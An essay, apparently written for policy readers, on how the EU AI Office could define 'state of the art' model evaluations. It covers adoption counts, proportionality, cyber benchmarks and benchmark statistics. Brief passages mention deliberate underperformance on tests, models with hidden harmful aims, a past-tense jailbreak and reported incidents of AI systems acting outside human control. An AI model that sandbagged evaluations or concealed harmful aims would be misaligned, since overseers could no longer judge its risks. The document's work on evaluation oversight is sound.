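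In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each benchmark independently, then all three resolved disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Although they chose developers that were already among the most open, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any benchmark, and the Opus 4 report no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's report at least partly met between 8 of 22 criteria on one benchmark and 11 of 20 on another.

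The reviewers took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports and found that developers had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven. For instance, none included a sample question or stated in advance what result would prove its conclusion about the model wrong. An adoption count that required full compliance with STREAM would therefore be zero for these three developers, even for biology benchmarks.

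Such details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. As Reed and colleagues point out, the easier version may be saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish between models. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. All three developers would count as users of this test, although they did not all run or report it in the same way.

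*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured openness more broadly. The 13 companies it assessed averaged 40 points out of 100, significantly less than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). A score may therefore partly reflect whether a company cooperated.

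This index is only a rough guide to testing, because it also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact. Its scores also go out of date quickly. xAI scored 14 points for Grok 3 and shared nothing about the model's risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. For a later model, Grok 4.1, xAI published benchmark results on biology, chemistry and hacking.

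### Flattering cards and low bars

System cards can make testing look better than it was. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards report about external tests. SecureBio publishes its own assessments alongside company reports where it can, so that its findings aren't taken out of context. Cards can also leave out good work. OpenAI says that some evaluators, including government institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private. Developers also have security reasons not to publish the details of biological tests.

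The AI Office could avoid part of this problem because signatories must report their evaluations to it directly, which would let it produce a much more accurate count than any outsider could. But providers cannot see each other's confidential reports, so a company could be behind its competitors and have no way to know. To keep the advantage of fair notice, the office would have to publish totals for each method.

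A more serious objection is that the regulated companies would set their own standard, and it could stay low. The institute asked seven experts to grade the nine companies, and no company scored above C+ for risk assessment. An A requires "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations", while a C stands for partial assessments with uneven validity and little external input. The experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so the exact grades don't mean much. Still, under a pure adoption rule, the practices these experts marked down would count as the state of the art.

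Popularity can also favour tests that are easy to run. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common biological tests in their latest model cards. These benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, and it was uncertain what their scores implied for real-world risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue more broadly that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its emerging safety practices are often out of line with established risk management, or may even undermine it. If they are right, general acceptance among AI developers is weaker evidence of quality than it would be among, say, pacemaker manufacturers.

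Common practice can also get worse. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. These changes show that several leading companies can lower a standard at around the same time, but they are only indirect evidence about testing, because the commitments concern what companies do about a danger.

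An adoption rule would also give companies a reason to avoid better tests, because each company that adopted one would bring it closer to being compulsory for every company, including itself. There is no sign that any developer has avoided a test for this reason, and cost and time are simpler explanations for the lack of uplift trials. But if adoption alone decided a method's level, Anthropic's decision not to run an uplift trial on Opus 4.7 would count against the method, even though the trials had not become less informative.

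Supporters of the adoption view could respond by counting only the most careful developers. But the regulator would have to judge the quality of developers' tests to decide which developers to count, and avoiding such judgements was a large part of the case for counting adoption.

### What adoption can establish

A more modest version of the view survives these objections, in which adoption identifies established practice and the state of the art is decided another way. Established practice in this sense matches the lowest level of the German scale and comes close to the Code's "best practice". But use is an imperfect sign of acceptance, since a company may run a test because it is cheap or familiar, without believing it is the best available.

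On the mid-2026 figures, benchmarks and elicitation have the strongest claim to be established practice as broad families, but the figures don't show that any particular benchmark or technique is established. Long agentic tasks qualify if the count includes only developers with safety frameworks, but fall just short if it includes all nine developers. Expert red-teaming has three confirmed users, but the disclosures don't show what share of developers actually use it. Uplift trials don't qualify by any of these measures.

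The size of the majority matters much less for the state of the art, because a method can reach that level on the German scale after a few comparable successes. A single developer's experience may therefore be important evidence. Anthropic's trials on Opus 4.6 show that a company can complete an uplift study on a commercial frontier model, even if no other developer follows. To decide whether the study measured the danger accurately, the AI Office would still need evidence about the method itself, or the judgement of experts outside the companies.

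## The view that independent validation decides, and how burden is weighed

In a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the think tank The Future Society, Eder and colleagues argue that the number of users a method has should not settle whether it is state of the art. They reason from the Code's definition that if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, providers' acceptance cannot be what makes a method state of the art. According to The Future Society, a wider community of experts, including academics, civil society groups and independent specialists, has to make that judgement.

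On this view, a company, a university group or a lone researcher can advance the state of the art, as long as the evidence is robust. That evidence could come from peer review, independent reproduction or a structured consultation of experts. How the state of the art is decided matters for evaluations because, of the several standards in the Code that change with the technology, it is the only one the Code expressly requires for model evaluation and for risk modelling, which means tracing how a model could lead to harm.

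### Three criteria and a register

Eder and colleagues propose three criteria for judging a claim that a method is state of the art:

- Availability: providers must be technically able to adopt the method. If publishing the details would be dangerous or would spoil the test, partial disclosure may be enough.
- Proportionality: the method should offer the best trade-off between effectiveness and burden. High or uncertain risks justify a heavier burden.
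- Verifiability: people outside the company must be able to scrutinise the method, which takes clear documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

The first criterion rules out methods that no provider could yet run, so it excludes much of the state of science. But it is slightly less strict than the German middle level. A test that university groups had tried only on freely downloadable models, and whose code they had published, would probably meet all three criteria if it were not too costly, but it would lack the practical proof the German level requires.

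The gaps Reed and colleagues found in reports on biology benchmarks suggest that requiring verifiability could exclude some popular tests, at least as developers report them.

The memo also sets out a three-step process. First, the AI Office and others watch for gaps, such as a new danger that no existing test covers. Then anyone with a possible solution sends the evidence to the office through a secure channel. Finally, the office assesses the method and announces whether it is now state of the art. Its panel of independent scientists gives an opinion on contested or especially important claims. The Future Society recommends that the office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to the sensitive details. This would give companies fair notice, which was the main attraction of counting adopters.

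The AI Office does not appear to have replied to the memo in public. The closest thing to official guidance is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers a different part of the Code, on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. It interprets the Code by its ordinary wording, context and purpose, and by the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). If the office read "state of the art" in the same way, *effet utile* would count against a definition that companies could meet by keeping their tests weak, and proportionality against demanding every advanced test, however burdensome.

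### When the EU can require a test

Proportionality also limits what a regulator can demand, whatever a method's status. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what this limit means for model evaluations in their *Science* article, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, which also hosted the workshops behind the article. They write in a personal capacity, so their analysis doesn't bind the Commission, but it is probably the best public clue to how the office's technical staff approach the problem.

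Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it reveals enough about the risk, and Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria for judging this. The evaluation should be realistic, for example by giving the model the incomplete information and messy system settings that a real attacker would face. It should be sensitive enough to register a meaningful change in ability. A saturated test cannot do this, nor can one so hard that every model scores near zero. It should also be specific, measuring something that a real route to harm would depend on, and rigorous by the standards of measurement science. Because each criterion is a matter of degree, they leave the required level to case-by-case judgement.

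"Necessary" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Several evaluations can pass this test, each the least burdensome way to reach its level of information. Together they form a Pareto frontier, along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

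One method can produce many different evaluations, because testers can add questions or give the model better tools. The invented figures below illustrate the consequences.

| Evaluation | Cost | Informativeness (0 to 100) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, short version | €1,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Method A, long version | €5,000 | 30 | No: B's short version costs less and reveals more |
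| Method B, short version | €4,000 | 45 | Yes |
| Method B, long version | €30,000 | 60 | Yes |
| Method C, short version | €40,000 | 50 | No: B's long version costs less and reveals more |
| Method C, long version | €100,000 | 80 | Yes |

If the regulator sets the minimum for suitability at 25, the short version of A is excluded too. The balancing step is then to choose among the remaining three evaluations by weighing the information each one gives against its burden. A higher or less certain risk justifies a more burdensome evaluation. The provider's size also matters, but a provider has a weaker case if it created the constraint itself, such as by setting an early release date.

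Mougan and colleagues suggest a tiered procedure to avoid misjudging this balance. Evaluators start with a test that takes few resources and stop if the model clearly fails it. If the model does well or the result is unclear, they move to more demanding tests until they are confident in their estimate of the risk, with the precautionary principle as a further reason to continue.

Eder and colleagues use the same frontier but build it into the definition of the state of the art, so an excessively burdensome test doesn't qualify. For Mougan and colleagues, such a test can be state of the art, but the regulator cannot require it. The difference could matter to a company that has signed the Code and so promised "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. Under Eder and colleagues' definition, the company never promised the excessive test, while under Mougan and colleagues' view it has to argue that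 a general principle of EU law overrides its promise. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* supports reading "state of the art" together with proportionality, and compares it with the rule in safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate their approach with the example of a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks relevant to this danger.

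The cheapest evaluation, *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), uses a version of the web server program Nginx with 14 planted flaws. The model is shown the file that contains the flaw and told what kind of crash to cause. It writes an input, learns whether the program crashed, criticises its own attempt and tries again, for up to 15 attempts in all.

For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 real systems containing flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One system lets a user delete another user's project because the software never checks permission. The model has to find a flaw, exploit a known one or repair it. An attack counts as exploiting a known flaw only if it works on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one. Testers adjust the difficulty by giving hints, from none to the full report of the flaw, and can give fewer as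 models improve.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the three benchmarks, contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. In the main version, the model receives the code and a written description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one.

| Benchmark | Number of flaws | Help given to the model | Reported burden |
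|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | 14, in one program | The faulty file and the type of crash | Fees of roughly $1 to $327 per model |
| BountyBench | 40, in 25 systems | Anything from no hint to a full report | Fees of about $80 to $860 per AI agent, plus up to tens of hours of manual work for each system or task added |
| CyberGym | 1,507, in 188 projects | Usually a written description | Over $40,000 in fees and 1,000 hours of chip time for a study of eleven models |

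Testing a model on more flaws makes its score more precise. If a model solves half of a set of independent tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 14 flaws, 8 points with 40 and just over 1 point with 1,507. This is one reason Mougan and colleagues consider CyberGym the most rigorous of the three, though it appears to be the most expensive.

The less burdensome test can still be enough for a weak model. Suppose a model solves none of the 14 tasks. If its true success rate on such tasks were 19%, it would fail all of them only about one time in twenty (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05), so its true rate is probably lower. The test also gives the model the faulty file, which a real attacker's model would first have to find among thousands of others, so there is little reason to run a harder test. If the model succeeds, the result is much less informative, because a model that can exploit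 a flaw someone has pointed out may be unable to find one. Running BountyBench or CyberGym then justifies the extra burden.

Even a clear failure needs checking. In Ristea and Mavroudis's tests, OpenAI's o1-preview refused some tasks that it later solved. Evaluators who mistook such refusals for inability would stop too early.

The example is less convincing for the most capable models. In 2024 o1-preview solved 13 of the 14 tasks, so a current frontier model should find the test easy, and running it would only confirm that evaluators need a harder one. Mougan and colleagues treat a benchmark as suitable for this purpose if there is no early evidence that it lacks sensitivity, but o1-preview's score is such evidence for frontier models. The test is more useful as a screen for small or specialised models.

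The three benchmarks also differ less in burden than the table suggests. For a company that can afford to train a systemic-risk model, $40,000 would be a negligible expense, and the company would not need to repeat the whole CyberGym study to test one model. Proportionality will matter more for methods that take months of expert time or give outsiders deep access to a company's systems.

### Why one label per method can mislead

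In the cyber example, the same benchmark could be adequate for a small model, too easy for a frontier model and irrelevant to biological weapons. Its level on the German scale does not show which of these applies. Even for one model and one risk, removing the written description of the flaw from CyberGym makes it a different test, because the model has to find a flaw for itself. A register would therefore need to list the version of the test, the risk and the models' level of ability, not only "CyberGym: state of the art".

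On this view, Anthropic's decision not to repeat its uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.7 does not count against the trials as a method. A new trial would have been disproportionate if cheaper tests gave enough confidence that the model posed no more biological risk than Opus 4.6. But if those tests were saturated, they could not have given that confidence, and the case for another trial would be strong.

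Under the Code, tiering suits the lighter tests that signatories run between full assessments, but just before release they have little scope to stop after a light test.

A register entry could also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, four months after the *Science* article, Shi, Rheem and colleagues wrote in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) that existing cyber evaluations did not capture the whole process from discovering a flaw to repairing it. Several of them had worked on the original CyberGym, which Mougan and colleagues had credited with highly realistic end-to-end testing of discovery and exploitation. The new benchmark covers the whole process for 920 flaws in 139 projects. The same month, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argued that tests on realistic simulated networks should be a core part of assessing frontier models, because an attacker who breaks into a web application still has to move through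 the network behind it.

### Who settles competing claims

Both accounts leave the final decision to the AI Office. In Eder and colleagues' account, anyone can submit evidence, but the office decides what it proves. In Mougan and colleagues' account, the regulator has some discretion over complex technical questions. They cite a 1991 case, *TU München*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission needs such discretion to do its work. A company that disagreed with the office about a benchmark would therefore find it hard to persuade a court to redo the analysis.

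However, the provider usually makes the first judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing means taking a position, and that nobody requires companies to disclose these decisions as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without dictating them. This would be especially useful under a tiered procedure, because the decision that a model has clearly failed the low-burden test ends the inquiry.

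Tiering also rewards a low score, which a provider could get by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts, whether on purpose or through lack of effort. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in measuring whether a model has high-impact capabilities. They recommend safeguards against deliberate underperformance, an expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks, and an update every six months. A simpler additional safeguard for a test as cheap as HonestCyberEval is to have an outside evaluator rerun it.

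Experts outside the companies have interests too. A researcher whose benchmark entered an official register would gain prestige, and perhaps paying clients. Mavroudis, for example, co-wrote both HonestCyberEval and the *Science* article that compares it with two rivals, and one of his co-authors on the article declares a financial stake in the AI security company Irregular. There is no sign that this distorted the comparison, which presents HonestCyberEval as the least realistic of the three. The evaluator criteria that the European Commission presented in July concern independence from the provider, so a register would also need a rule about researchers who judge their own methods.

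### Comparing what different tests reveal

The necessity test works only if the regulator can tell when one evaluation is at least as informative as another. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can show this. They call for a set of measures, each reported with its uncertainty, and for a value judgement where the evidence is not enough to decide.

In the example Mougan and colleagues give, CyberGym includes far more software flaws than BountyBench, but they are mostly memory errors in C or C++ programs. BountyBench includes only 40 flaws but covers nine of the ten categories in a widely used list of web security risks. Mougan and colleagues conclude that each of the three benchmarks they compare can provide information that neither of the others provides at a lower burden. The necessity test therefore eliminates none of them, and the choice depends on the balancing step,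 which they leave open because it depends on the particular model. Almost any test will be best at something if enough dimensions are compared, so the necessity test will seldom rule anything out unless the AI Office first decides which differences matter.

Biological tests are even harder to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so two evaluations of the same danger may not be comparable.

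A more practical approach would be to run a cheap test and a demanding one on the same models, and count how often the cheap test clears a model that the demanding one would have flagged. Regulators most need to know this error rate when they use the cheap test as a screen. But there are few frontier models to test. If the cheap test cleared eight models and the demanding test found nothing alarming in any of them, the true rate of wrong clearances could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31). Adding older models would enlarge the sample but could miss whatever is new about the latest ones.

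### Checking secret tests

Some evaluations have to stay at least partly secret. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information, and a published test can leak into training data. The availability criterion allows for this through partial disclosure, but verifiability still requires reproducible results, and outsiders cannot reproduce the parts of an evaluation that are kept secret.

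A small group of vetted evaluators could confirm that the provider ran the test as described, repeat it, and judge whether it measures the danger. Everyone else would have to rely on their report, so the evaluators' independence and the rules on what they can publish matter a great deal.

The AI Office has only begun work on those rules. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The agenda includes how to credit evaluators for confidential work, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the missing material affects its conclusions. Such a statement would help readers tell whether a provider had redacted dangerous instructions or a weakness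 in the test.

Vetted evaluators can establish that a secret test works, but that does not make the test available to other companies. A provider can hardly breach its duty by failing to run a rival's test that it has never seen. The AI Office would have to give other providers enough detail to build an equivalent before it could expect the whole industry to match the test.

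## The case for requiring research-stage methods and the case that no method is mature

The adoption view and the validation view both place the state of the art among methods that already work to some degree. Two other, more radical positions reject that premise. The first is that a developer whose model could contribute to mass deaths should have to follow the latest research, even where practice has not caught up. The second is that evaluation is too young a science for the law to hold anyone to a particular method.

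### The precautionary argument

The precautionary position is modelled on nuclear licensing. German law ties a reactor licence to the state of science, and the Constitutional Court explained in *Kalkar* that the authority must refuse the licence if the latest science shows a need for a precaution that engineers cannot yet build. Regulators in most industries improve their standards after accidents, but a single accident with a reactor or an engineered pathogen could do unacceptable harm.

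Supporters can find some of this reasoning in the Code. Its seventh recital gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment, and its definition of the state of the art starts with the forefront of research. However, the recital's only practical conclusion is that signatories should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. That is a good reason to test for dangers that today's models do not yet pose, but it does not settle how advanced the tests must be.

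The example safeguards in Measure 5.1 include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that nobody can yet provide robust guarantees of this kind. The drafters were therefore willing to name a technique that is still at the research stage, although signatories can choose other safeguards.

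Civil society groups made the political case for urgency in an open letter to the European Council in November. Its supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the groups point to new models with dangerous hacking abilities and to incidents in which AI systems outside human control attacked European computer systems. They want the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to removing a model from the market.

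On testing, however, the letter calls for verification of companies' results, not for research-stage methods. Verification tends to favour settled methods, because an inspector can repeat a documented benchmark much more easily than an experimental technique. Closer access would help inspectors assess experimental techniques. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. A team that watched a new test from start to finish could judge it without rebuilding it.

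The EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group take a more moderate position in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement from November 2026. They call for stronger testing of deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The clearest example of a deployment that is hard to reverse is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because the developer cannot recall them. But the advisers also want regulation to be proportionate, so their statement falls well short of demanding a nuclear standard for every advanced model.

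### Requiring a test that nobody can run reliably

When a precaution is not yet feasible, nuclear regulators withhold permission. The AI Act gives the Commission no such option, because a provider does not need its approval before putting a model on the market.

Signatories to the Code have nevertheless accepted something similar. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The safety margin must account for weaknesses in the evaluations and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If no test can reliably assess a severe danger, a signatory may have to delay or restrict its model even though no better test was available. The main difference from the reactor case is that the company makes this decision itself.

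The nuclear comparison is also weaker for evaluations than for safeguards. An extra containment wall may protect people even if engineers are unsure how much it helps, but an evaluation is a measurement and can mislead if it is poor.

Suppose that one in ten models has a hidden harmful aim, and that an experimental test flags 60% of those models but also 30% of the harmless ones. If the test flags a model, the chance that it has the aim rises from 10% to about 18% (0.06/0.33). If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to about 6% (0.04/0.67). Either result is worth knowing, but neither would justify much confidence. If the test instead flagged 95% of the harmful models and 5% of the harmless ones, the chance would rise to about 68% for a flagged model and fall to about 0.6% for an unflagged one. With a new method, evaluators often don't know the error rates, so they can't make this calculation.

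A regulator could therefore reasonably require a developer to run an experimental test and report the result, partly because researchers learn a test's error rates by trying it on commercial models. It would be much less reasonable to accept a clean result as evidence of safety, or to fine a developer because the test produced a wrong result.

Some campaigners would shift the whole burden of proof to companies. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU institutions, calls for a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until companies can "prove to independent evaluators that they are safe". If "prove" means a robust guarantee, no company could meet that condition with present methods, so the pause would last until the science improved. This policy is coherent, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between tests. It also goes further than *Kalkar*,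 where the court accepted that no law can exclude every conceivable risk and that the public must live with very remote ones.

The more moderate views already address part of the precautionary concern. Eder and colleagues' availability criterion excludes only methods that no provider can run, and a duty to run those would achieve nothing. The Code also permits methods beyond the state of the art, and its sixth recital encourages signatories to develop them, so a developer worried about a new danger can test for it without waiting for experts to agree.

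Permitting research-stage methods does not make a developer use them if it would rather not know the results. The dispute is over whether to require techniques that a provider could run and that have given promising results on small models but remain unproven on commercial ones. The precautionary argument for requiring them is reasonable where a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, as it might be for a highly capable model with downloadable weights. It is much less persuasive for a model that the developer can withdraw within hours.

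### The argument that evaluation is too young

The opposite position starts from the weakness of existing tests. Bengio and colleagues describe research on measuring AI capabilities and real-world effects as "immature and fragmented". They identify an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be after release. In one study they cite, language models fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. For example, other researchers got past models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

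Bengio and colleagues covered evidence published before December 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, and the tests don't seem to have caught up. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a July meeting of nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. The problems speakers described included evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power available to a model in real use, and benchmarks whose expert graders are now less capable than the models they grade.

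Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in risk management by cause. Some arise because companies fail to apply methods that experts already agree on, some because AI does not fit established risk management, and some from a lack of consensus. They place two of the central problems of evaluation in this third category: how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve, and how to draw conclusions from them about real-world effects. They also point out that a capability test measures what a model can do, which is only one part of a risk. The likelihood of harm also depends on who uses the model, what else they need to cause harm and which safeguards they face, and there is little guidance on how to combine test results with these factors.

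This leads to an objection about legal certainty. If specialists cannot agree on which test is valid, a company cannot know which one will satisfy the AI Office, and threatening it with a fine for choosing wrongly seems unfair. Industry has long worried about the burden of the Act as a whole. While the Act was still a draft, the *Open Letter EU AI Act*, whose signatories included the head of the German AI Association, asked for "proportionate, forward looking legislation" that would help Europe compete. But a forward-looking law involves some uncertainty, and lawmakers accepted it when they decided not to list the required tests.

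### What immaturity changes about the duty

The evidence that evaluation methods are immature does not show that the duty to evaluate should lapse. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too early may be ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, finds growing agreement across jurisdictions that the evaluation gap needs closing promptly. A duty to test would help close it by making companies produce data on how well the tests work.

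A long list of unsolved problems can also make a field look worse than it is. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many of the problems they list are visible only because researchers have made substantial progress, and that areas with few listed problems may simply be less explored. Two of those colleagues, Luise Eder and Amin Oueslati, also proposed the criteria for deciding which methods are state of the art, so they evidently see no contradiction between listing the field's weaknesses and holding companies to its best methods.

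Inconclusive tests have already influenced important decisions. In 2025, several developers could not rule out from their tests that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. The tests were useful without measuring the danger precisely, because the developers treated the remaining uncertainty as a reason for caution.

The legal texts contain no exemption for an immature field either. Signatories to the Code promise state-of-the-art evaluations, even though its sixth recital states that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The Commission has not waited for the science to settle before using its powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in October, ten weeks after those powers took effect, although that case concerns safety incidents and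 not the quality of a company's tests.

The objection that no method is mature loses much of its force because "state of the art" is a relative standard. It requires the best available method, and one method can be the best even when all of them are flawed. If two tests for the same danger both miss many cases, but one misses fewer at a similar cost, a provider cannot excuse using the worse test by pointing out that neither is good. Immaturity therefore lowers what a provider must do to satisfy the duty. For signatories, it also makes a release harder to justify, because weaker tests call for a wider safety margin.

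A relative standard only partly answers the objection. If experts cannot rank the candidate methods, "best available" means little, and the fairest course is to let a provider choose any serious candidate and explain its choice. A test that performs no better than guessing adds nothing, even if no better test exists. Signatories have also promised more than a relative standard, because the Code requires external validity. For some dangers, perhaps including large-scale manipulation, the best available test may lack external validity. The AI Office would then have to decide whether an honest account of the test's limits is enough. It probably should be, provided that the provider also takes those limits into account when it decides whether to release the model.

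### Four questions of fact

People who disagree about the law would often agree about a particular method if they knew the answers to four questions:

- How often does the method give a wrong answer? Evaluators can repeat the test under slightly different conditions, and try it on models in which they have planted a known ability or flaw. Small changes in the wording of prompts can alter results considerably, according to Ziosi and colleagues. As long as the error rate is unknown, it is hard to place a method above the state of science.
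- Has an independent team reproduced the results? The team should have no ties to the developer of the model or the inventor of the test. If a company repeats its own test and gets the same score, it may only have repeated the same mistake.
- Can a provider finish the test before release? The Code's guideline of 20 business days may be too short for a novel method. Commercial pressure makes long tests harder to sustain, because a company that delays a release may lose customers to less cautious rivals, as Bengio and colleagues note. A sound method that takes six months could still inform decisions about the next model.
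- Do evaluators follow a common protocol? Article 55 asks for standardised protocols, and Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how external evaluators should work. An international network of government institutes, to which the EU belongs, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Without a shared procedure, two competent teams can reach different results on the same model, and a regulator cannot tell which of them to believe.

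## Automated capability benchmarks

Benchmarks come closer to having a common protocol than the other methods in use. Evaluators largely agree on how to run a benchmark, but much less on what a score proves.

### How a benchmark run works

The evaluator puts each of the benchmark's questions or tasks, called items, into a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt may also include an instruction to reply with a single letter. Models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The evaluator chooses how much randomness to allow, how much the model may reason before answering, and how many attempts it gets.

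Software then scores each answer. The simplest rule gives one point if the answer matches the stored solution and none otherwise. For a hacking task, a program can check whether the attack worked. Where no program can check whether an answer is good, evaluators often use a model grader, which has its own problems.

Finally, the software combines the item scores into one number, whose meaning depends on how they are combined. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task at each independent attempt. Its expected average score is 30%, but if the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The average is a better guide to reliability, though the 83% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

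### How precise a score is

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70%. If the questions are a random sample of all similar questions, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%, so another model that scores 74% may be no better.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) refined this calculation in its February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*). The standard error above is valid for the wider population but too large for the benchmark's own questions.

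This is because chance affects the result through both the choice of questions and the model's inconsistency on each question. In the example, the total variance of a single answer is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Suppose 0.14 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.07 from inconsistency.

| Attempts per question | Standard error for these 200 questions | Standard error for all similar questions |
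|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(0.07/200) ≈ 1.9 points | √(0.21/200) ≈ 3.2 points |
| 5 | √(0.014/200) ≈ 0.8 points | √(0.154/200) ≈ 2.8 points |

Repeating the test more than halves the first error but barely reduces the second, which depends mainly on the number of questions. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), repetition is also useful because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to guard against than one that fails unpredictably, even if their average scores are equal.

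NIST AI 800-3 estimates the two sources of variation with a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this statistical model assumes log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d, where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. NIST applied the approach to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and got accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The method requires extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. NIST also found that question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the AI models found the questions. A developer should therefore be careful about inferring expert ability from success on questions labelled "expert".

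According to NIST, mixed models are well established in other fields, but few AI evaluators use them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a recent exception, used them to account for repeated answers to the same prompt. Mixed models are therefore state of the art, the middle level of the German scale.

The distinction also matters for the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which depends on benchmark scores. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. The Code doesn't specify which comparison counts, but the wider one seems more appropriate because a dangerous ability matters beyond the 200 questions in the test.

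### The case for established practice

Almost every developer reports benchmark scores for general ability. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and found that all five had used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched a model in October with a chart of results from 14 evaluations (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Using benchmarks to assess severe risks is less common. Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's data did so.

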